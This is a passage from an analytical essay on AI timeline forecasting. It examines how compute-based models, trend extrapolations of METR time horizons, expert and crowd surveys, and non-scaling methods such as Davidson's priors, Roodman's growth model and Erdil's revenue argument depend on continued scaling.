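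| Training compute per year | Algorithms per year | Time horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 3.5× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| 2.05× (half speed) | 3.5× | 2.4× | 9 months |
| 2.05× (half speed) | 1.87× (half speed) | 1.8× | 14 months |
| No growth | 3.5× | 1.8× | 15 months |

The first row matches METR's long-run trend only because Whitfill and colleagues chose the rate of algorithmic progress that makes the equation fit. That rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year. In the other rows, halving the growth of compute adds two months to the doubling time if algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute, but doubles it if algorithmic progress depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

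### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

We cannot test this proportionality with historical data, because compute growth did not change enough between 2019 and 2025 to show how horizons would respond. When two quantities each grow at a steady rate, the ratio of their growth rates is constant, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, and would have fitted the horizon trend just as well.

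Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the developers used nearly the same methods for every size within a family. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

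The researchers estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran METR's tasks only on Llama, and less carefully than METR usually does. The resulting 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted a single slope to all the data but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for those different levels (R-squared of 0.906).

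The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, although larger models benefit from more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that should have given the same training loss (average error in predicting text). R-squared then rose to 0.949.

This reasonably supports one part of the argument, that more training compute lengthens horizons at a steady rate when algorithms stay the same. However, the 30 points come from fewer than 30 models, because each model counts once for every benchmark. Both model families also belong to one generation of AI. The test provides no evidence on whether research compute determines how fast algorithms improve, the assumption that separates a nine-month doubling time from a 14-month one.

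Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve in which each extra order of magnitude of compute yields a little less fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. When Whitfill and colleagues reran their forecast with this curve, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. So if returns to compute are diminishing, their main forecast understates the effect of a slowdown.

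### How long a slowdown would delay the forecasts

The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–30 rate. It predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the plain trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Milestones that require higher reliability are delayed more because they come later, and a slowdown delays later milestones most, as in compute-based models. If the growth rate halves after two years, a milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives three years late.

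Whitfill and colleagues assumed that labour does not limit algorithmic progress. To test this, they added human researchers to the model, with labour making up about two thirds of the research input. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They note that a company short of money for chips would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

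Human labour makes so little difference because a company's staff grows much more slowly than its compute. Research labour supplied by AI might not lag in this way. With the same weights, if compute growth falls from 4.2-fold a year to half that speed, the doubling time lengthens from about eight and a half months to 15. If AI also made the effective amount of research labour grow fivefold a year, the doubling time would be about nine months, so the slowdown in compute would have little effect. But this calculation assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments, and how far it can is disputed.

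### A speed-up that compute does not explain

Growth in time horizons has already sped up once without a proportional rise in compute growth. The doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, against 196 days over the whole period, so horizons have been growing 2.2 times as fast. If compute growth had to rise in proportion, it would have gone from 4.2-fold to more than twentyfold a year, but OpenAI's R&D compute stayed close to its existing trend through 2025.

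Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the acceleration is real. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* and sharpness *a* for each question, using the formula:

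probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit more able has a 73% chance. This puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data available up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated this. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

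On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. The two-line fit is also limited as a forecasting tool because nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed.

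WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. This suggests the acceleration was limited to the kinds of tasks developers were training models to do. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration there.

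### Competing explanations

Even if reasoning models explain the acceleration, Epoch AI could not separate the effects of three changes made within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and trained them to produce reasoning steps. Training models to produce reasoning steps counts as algorithmic progress, but the other two changes also used more compute, some of it outside the training run.

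Pretraining loss helps separate them. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and it is what scaling laws traditionally describe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

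*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that a measure of pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in 2022–2025. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a change in trend at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output when they answer, so benchmark scores can rise without a better pretrained model.

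gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but less markedly, perhaps because it had kept falling before then. This fits gw's account, though it does not rule out others. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's figures, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

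These results make it hard to treat ability as a function of one quantity, as Whitfill and colleagues do. Ability rose between GPT-4o and o3 with little change in pretraining, and pretraining then improved sharply without a matching jump in measured ability. A forecaster could keep the equation by counting reinforcement learning as an increase in *A*, but then *A* can jump for reasons that have little to do with growth in research compute.

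The other main explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's pace of AI R&D has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger still adds to, questions that reading. On the ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it doubled too. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they were not good enough at the time. The second could therefore be the same change in training, reaching Anthropic a year later. This is a simple explanation and deserves more weight than it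 usually gets, but two breaks of similar size can have different causes. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in early 2025, so the explanation also requires its large-scale reinforcement learning to have started well after that.

None of these explanations makes time horizons independent of scaling. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and automated research all use computing power, even if the usual figures for training compute leave it out. The speed-up does show that the growth rate of training compute does not determine the growth rate of horizons. An extrapolation assumes that compute and algorithms together will keep producing the same rate of improvement. A compute-based model makes almost the same assumption, since it adds their growth rates to get the growth of effective compute, but its author has to state those rates.

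### What an upward break means for an extrapolation

A straight-line forecast assumes a constant growth rate, so its dates are too late if growth speeds up. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

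Forecasters can respond by fitting the line only to recent models, but they then have to decide where the new trend starts. Counting from 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models from 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days (models from 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
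| 89 days (models from 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of period moves the one-month date by 13 months and the one-year date by 26. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, at the bottom of its interval, every date in the table would be 3.5 to 7.5 months later.

Which row to use depends on why progress sped up, and the data alone cannot show that. If developers were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, the fast period should end, and *METR Time Horizons* includes a line that returns to the seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. If AI is speeding up research, even the 89-day row could be too slow. Once the trend changes, extrapolating it therefore requires a theory of AI progress, which the method had appeared not to need.

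A downward break would raise the same problem, and forecasters could take a while to notice it. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, then eight months later the newest model's horizon would be half what the old trend line predicted. METR's error bars have usually allowed for a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a forecaster could still extend the old line for most of a year after it stopped being accurate.

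## What surveys and crowd forecasts rest on

A survey answer is usually just a date or a probability, so Perry's test has to be indirect. A researcher can read the reasons forecasters give, ask them what they would expect if compute grew more slowly, and check whether their forecast dates change when the trend data change.

### Dates that depend on the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which produced the 2047 forecast mentioned earlier. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This assumption excludes a world war but not a chip shortage, so respondents who expected compute growth to stall could factor that into their forecasts.

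The wording of the questions made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching the milestone by certain years, and their answers put the date with a 50% chance 34 years away. The other half gave the years by which the milestone would reach certain probabilities, and their answers put that date 17 years away. Another question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the answer of 2047 for every task.

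A forecaster who calculates a date from a growth rate should get the same date however the question is asked. These gaps suggest that most respondents did no such calculation, so their answers probably don't rest on a precise assumption about scaling, though they may rest on a vague one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

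The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's question about AGI, defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

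Because those years are conditional, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057, halfway between their conditional median of 2050 and their 75th percentile of 2065. Both 2050 and 2057 are decades later than the AI Futures Model's forecasts, so this panel is a counterexample to the claim that timeline methods agree.

### The reasons forecasters give

Some forecasters say openly that their forecasts depend on continued scaling. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a 2025 article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that more computing power and more researchers were driving AI progress, and that this seemed set to continue until at least 2028. If it did, AI would probably be able to complete projects lasting several months.

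Other forecasters do much the same with less explanation. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress that year, and Epoch AI later read the reasons some of them gave. Many seemed to have forecast AI companies' revenue by extrapolating from past growth of two- to threefold a year. Some forecast benchmark results by extrapolating from past scores, while others argued from how hard the tasks looked or how much effort developers would put into them.

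AI Digest's respondents are not typical, since half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. In a 2025 survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

People who doubt that scaling will be enough can still give dates, because they may expect someone to find a different approach. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI cannot learn from video nearly as well as from text, and that more compute and data would not fix this. Its author still expects researchers to solve the problem eventually, "barring catastrophe".

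Suppose a respondent in 2025 gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and no chance after that. If scaling doesn't produce AGI, the respondent thinks it will take a breakthrough, which has a 3% chance of arriving each year. The respondent's median date for AGI is then 2040. If scaling failed completely, only the chance of a breakthrough would remain and the median would move to late 2047, whereas a forecaster who relied only on scaling would have no date at all.

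This respondent's forecast doesn't require more compute to keep making AI more capable, but it does require researchers to keep having good ideas, which is a broad version of the condition that algorithms keep improving. If good ideas come mainly from experiments, the forecast date also depends on research compute. The AAAI result is therefore evidence against a scaling premise shared by all forecasters, but only if "scaling" means making present systems bigger.

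### Answers to conditional questions

Grace and colleagues came close to asking researchers directly how much AI depends on compute. They asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, decline in the cost of computing, training data, funding, and improvement in algorithms.

Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But they thought every input mattered substantially. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress.

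The answers still imply that dates depend on compute. Take a respondent in 2023 who expects AI to surpass people at every task in 24 years, and who thinks that halving the fall in computing costs would have cut the rate of progress by 40%. If that also holds in future, 24 years of progress would take 40. With a cut of 20%, it would take 30. (These percentages are only illustrations.)

But this evidence is weak. Individual answers varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, because AI companies spend much of their funding on compute. And the period when computing was cheap and models were small may not be a good guide to the next decade.

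According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a 2022 forecasting tournament also asked about the inputs themselves, including algorithmic progress and spending on the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2081. When a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited that date as a reason for doubt, another replied that the superforecasters had also been very wrong about compute. Such an error would weaken the 2081 forecast only if they had based it on their compute forecasts, and superforecasters often start instead from how rarely such large changes happen.

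METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about a possible speed-up in AI progress. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had been growing twelvefold a year, fitting that growth into two years would require a rate of about 1,700-fold a year. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

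Both groups doubted that physical compute would grow much faster. They thought a rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

The participants then had to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how capable AI would become, rather than what would follow. But a few answers can shift the median of such a small group, and some participants' answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude.

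### Do panels extrapolate the trend?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast METR's time horizons, so its forecasts can be compared directly with the trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The table shows the panel's forecasts and what METR's three doubling times would have implied if the 80% horizon grew at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

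| Forecast | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Date of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts' median | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public's median | 3 hours | 2037 |

For the rest of 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected growth slightly slower than even the long-run trend. After that, the experts expected a sharp slowdown. In their median forecasts, going from 3.4 hours to eight, or 1.2 doublings, takes three or four years.

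The panel's forecasts therefore do not assume that time horizons will keep growing at their past rate. The experts may have expected compute growth to slow, or doubted that anyone would build tasks good enough to measure longer horizons. They may also have given a cautious number without a particular slowdown in mind. Slower growth would undermine these forecasts much less than it would undermine an extrapolation of the past trend.

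On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

### How forecasts move when the data move

Individual forecasters who publish their reasons respond to trend data much more quickly:

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
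| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence | At least most of a decade away | By 2030 |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. The forecast still moved later because Greenblatt had allowed for even faster progress.

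Greenblatt also expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, and thought growth in compute would probably start to slow in about four years. He gave roughly a 25% chance to an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, which would require doublings every 96 days.

Eight months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their forecasts. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. The 15-month difference is about as large as his whole revision, though he also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The group also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research soon.

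In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Even they went beyond simple extrapolation. As in their model, they expected slower growth in compute and labour to delay this rise unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.

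The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives quite different reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 2026. He argues that AI research suits such systems even better, because a mathematician often wants a new theory, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model more capable, which it can test.

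Patel's argument holds only if AI's success on problems with checkable answers carries over to AI research and there is enough research compute to test the ideas AI produces. It doesn't extrapolate a trend in compute or time horizons, but a chip shortage might still delay Patel's date, even if that success does carry over.

Patel's revision and the one that Lifland and colleagues made the same month were not independent, since both cited METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many people who changed their forecasts after that report should have done so earlier, because the AI companies had already published similar information. If so, several forecasts moved together partly because one report prompted forecasters to reconsider.

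Large surveys are harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast for AI that surpasses people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060, although training compute was growing very quickly. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents may have ignored compute and reacted to products they could use. But the forecast would also have stayed stable if they had expected the growth in compute, because forecasts should change only when something unexpected happens.

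### The scorecards

Epoch AI compared AI Digest's forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was under way:

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
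| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But threefold growth from there would have given only $19.2 billion, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

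People who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. One reason is that a forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AI to surpass humans later, if they doubt that the scores are good evidence of how well AI can do real work.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, checked a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by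 the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a 2025 panel survey reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

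### Shared premise or shared caution?

Most of these errors were in the same direction, as we would expect if the forecasters shared a false premise. But the forecasters could also have been cautious for different reasons, or have chosen low numbers because a forecast of very fast progress sounds foolish.

The revenue error seems to come from a shared assumption that failed. Many forecasters seem to have expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but growth rose to almost fivefold. On Cybench, by contrast, Epoch AI thought that some forecasts were low because the forecasters had not extrapolated at all. They judged the tasks to be hard, or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might alarm people.

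Todd says that in early 2025 he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. That was reasonable, but it guaranteed an error whichever trend continued. When the faster trend held, everyone who had hedged this way had predicted progress that was too slow, even without believing that the slower trend would continue.

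Two crowds forecast scores on the FrontierMath benchmark. AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answering several months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Both groups could see the same past scores, so they must have differed in what they expected to happen next. All crowds are therefore unlikely to share a single premise.

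General caution doesn't explain every result either. AI Digest's respondents expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure was 0.6%. They also overestimated SWE-bench scores. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. The consistent underestimates are mainly of AI's abilities and the revenue from selling AI.

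The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so one unexpected acceleration can make dozens of forecasts too low. Eighteen months of a continued fast trend is closer to one observation than to dozens, and it cannot show how the same forecasters would do in a slowdown.

If scaling slowed, the dates forecast by AI Digest's respondents, and by individuals who revise theirs with each new time horizon, would probably turn out too early, as would those from compute-based models and benchmark extrapolations. But the expert panel already expects an eight-hour horizon to take several years longer than the trend implies, so slower growth could make its forecast more accurate, even if the experts never thought about chips.

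## Forecasts made without scaling trends

A forecasting method that needed none of the four conditions of continued scaling could support more confidence in a forecast than methods that all rely on those conditions. The four main candidates start from the record of past research projects, ten thousand years of economic growth, researchers' sense of how far their fields have come, and the AI industry's revenue. Compute matters in three of them.

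### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much work and computing has gone into the field, and that nobody has built AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

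The traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next try after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years of failure up to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which are absurdly high estimates for such a hard problem.

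Davidson therefore chooses a lower chance for the first year, 1/*N*. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is:

1 / (*N* + *n*)

His central value for *N* is 300, which he chose by looking at comparable efforts. One comparison is with ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, where eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Another is with famous mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is resolved each year. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak and thinks *N* could reasonably be anywhere from 100 to 1,000.

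With *N* at 300, the chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. An *N* of 100 gives 8.9%, and an *N* of 1,000 gives 1.5%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 4.2% falls to 2.6%, mostly because only ten of the sixteen years remain. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370.

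This calculation assumes only that researchers keep trying, with roughly the same chance of success each year. It doesn't depend on growth in compute or a trend in ability. But Davidson also made versions that measure trials by growth in inputs instead of by years. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, and in another, it is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so these versions have more trials per year, and their central estimates for 2036 are 8% and 15%.

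Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30%, gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. (Karnofsky's table lists this forecast as 13% by 2060.) More than half of the 8% comes from the version that counts compute. If the largest training run never grew again, that version would add nothing and the total would drop below 4%. Compute also affects the starting date. Davidson put some weight on counting failures only from 2000, because computing power comparable to the brain became affordable around then.

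A result of 4% or 8% is not evidence against forecasters who expect AGI around 2030, because the method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since AI was then so far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low. The figure is more useful as a starting point. To move from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

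### Ten thousand years of economic growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses historical data to estimate how the growth of the world economy depends on its size. World output, in 1990 dollars, rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, and on average it has doubled faster as it has grown.

Roodman explains the acceleration with a simple economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If this continues without delays or shortages, output becomes infinite at a finite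 date.

Roodman added random shocks to a model of this kind and fitted it to the historical data. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might grow explosively or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

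This model does not include chips, training runs or benchmarks, so of the four it depends least on scaling. It still extrapolates a trend, and that trend may have ended, since growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history. A similar calculation has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

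Roodman's date is most directly comparable with Cotra's. Open Philanthropy describes the transformative AI in Cotra's report as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, and the report gives it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. In Roodman's model, the chance of growth of at least 30% a year reaches 50% by 2043. These forecasts of nearly the same event are seven years apart, although one is based on brains and chips and the other on economic history.

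The agreement between Roodman's and Cotra's forecasts is some evidence, because a mistake about algorithmic progress could not have affected Roodman's data, but it is weak evidence. Roodman's range runs from 2031 to 2063, so his model would have seemed to agree with almost any date Cotra was likely to reach. His median also stayed at 2047 while Cotra's moved to 2040, because AI developments don't affect his forecast until they show up in world output.

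### How far each field had come

*AI Progress Estimate* describes an informal survey that Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research, began in 2012. He asked people with about twenty years in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. Typical answers were 5–10%, and respondents usually saw no acceleration. At 5% every twenty years, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

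The answers varied widely. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists less than 1% for robotic grasping and 20% for language processing, while experts on constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of rules) said machines had surpassed people long ago. The survey had only about 15 respondents, and Open Philanthropy noted that they were people Hanson had happened to ask.

A larger sample gave very different dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers:

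| Respondents | Median years to human-level AI, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field (eight people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 |

The 36 years match what the 2016 respondents said when asked directly for a date. The same people answered both questions, so the match is mostly evidence that their answers were consistent.

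Hanson's method relies on progress continuing at "the same pace", which implicitly assumes something about compute. By Davidson's figures, computing became 11 orders of magnitude cheaper between 1956 and 2020, or about 3.4 every twenty years. If cheaper computing drove the progress that Hanson's respondents saw, another 380 years at that pace would involve 65 more orders of magnitude. Cotra's evolution anchor was only about 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, and human-level AI seems unlikely to need so much more compute than evolution used.

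The percentages probably do not translate into time this way. An ability that doubles every four years could go from 0.16% of its target to 5% in 20 years, then cover the remaining 95% in another 17. Hanson's late dates are therefore poor evidence against earlier ones.

### Erdil's case for later dates

The main current alternative to short timelines also starts from a trend. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, thought no benchmark measured progress towards this, so he used the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level.

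If revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, the date would be seven or eight years away. Erdil expected growth to slow, because it usually does as an industry gets larger. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash. Since early 2023, Nvidia's yearly revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter. If that continued, the date would be centuries away. Erdil thought that was too pessimistic, so he assumed that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

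Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, this takes seven years. If the rate falls by 30% with each doubling, it takes 26 years, and if the rate halves with each doubling, as it does in linear growth, it takes 127. Erdil's late date therefore depends mostly on the slowdown he expects. He put the chance of automation within ten years at about 30%.

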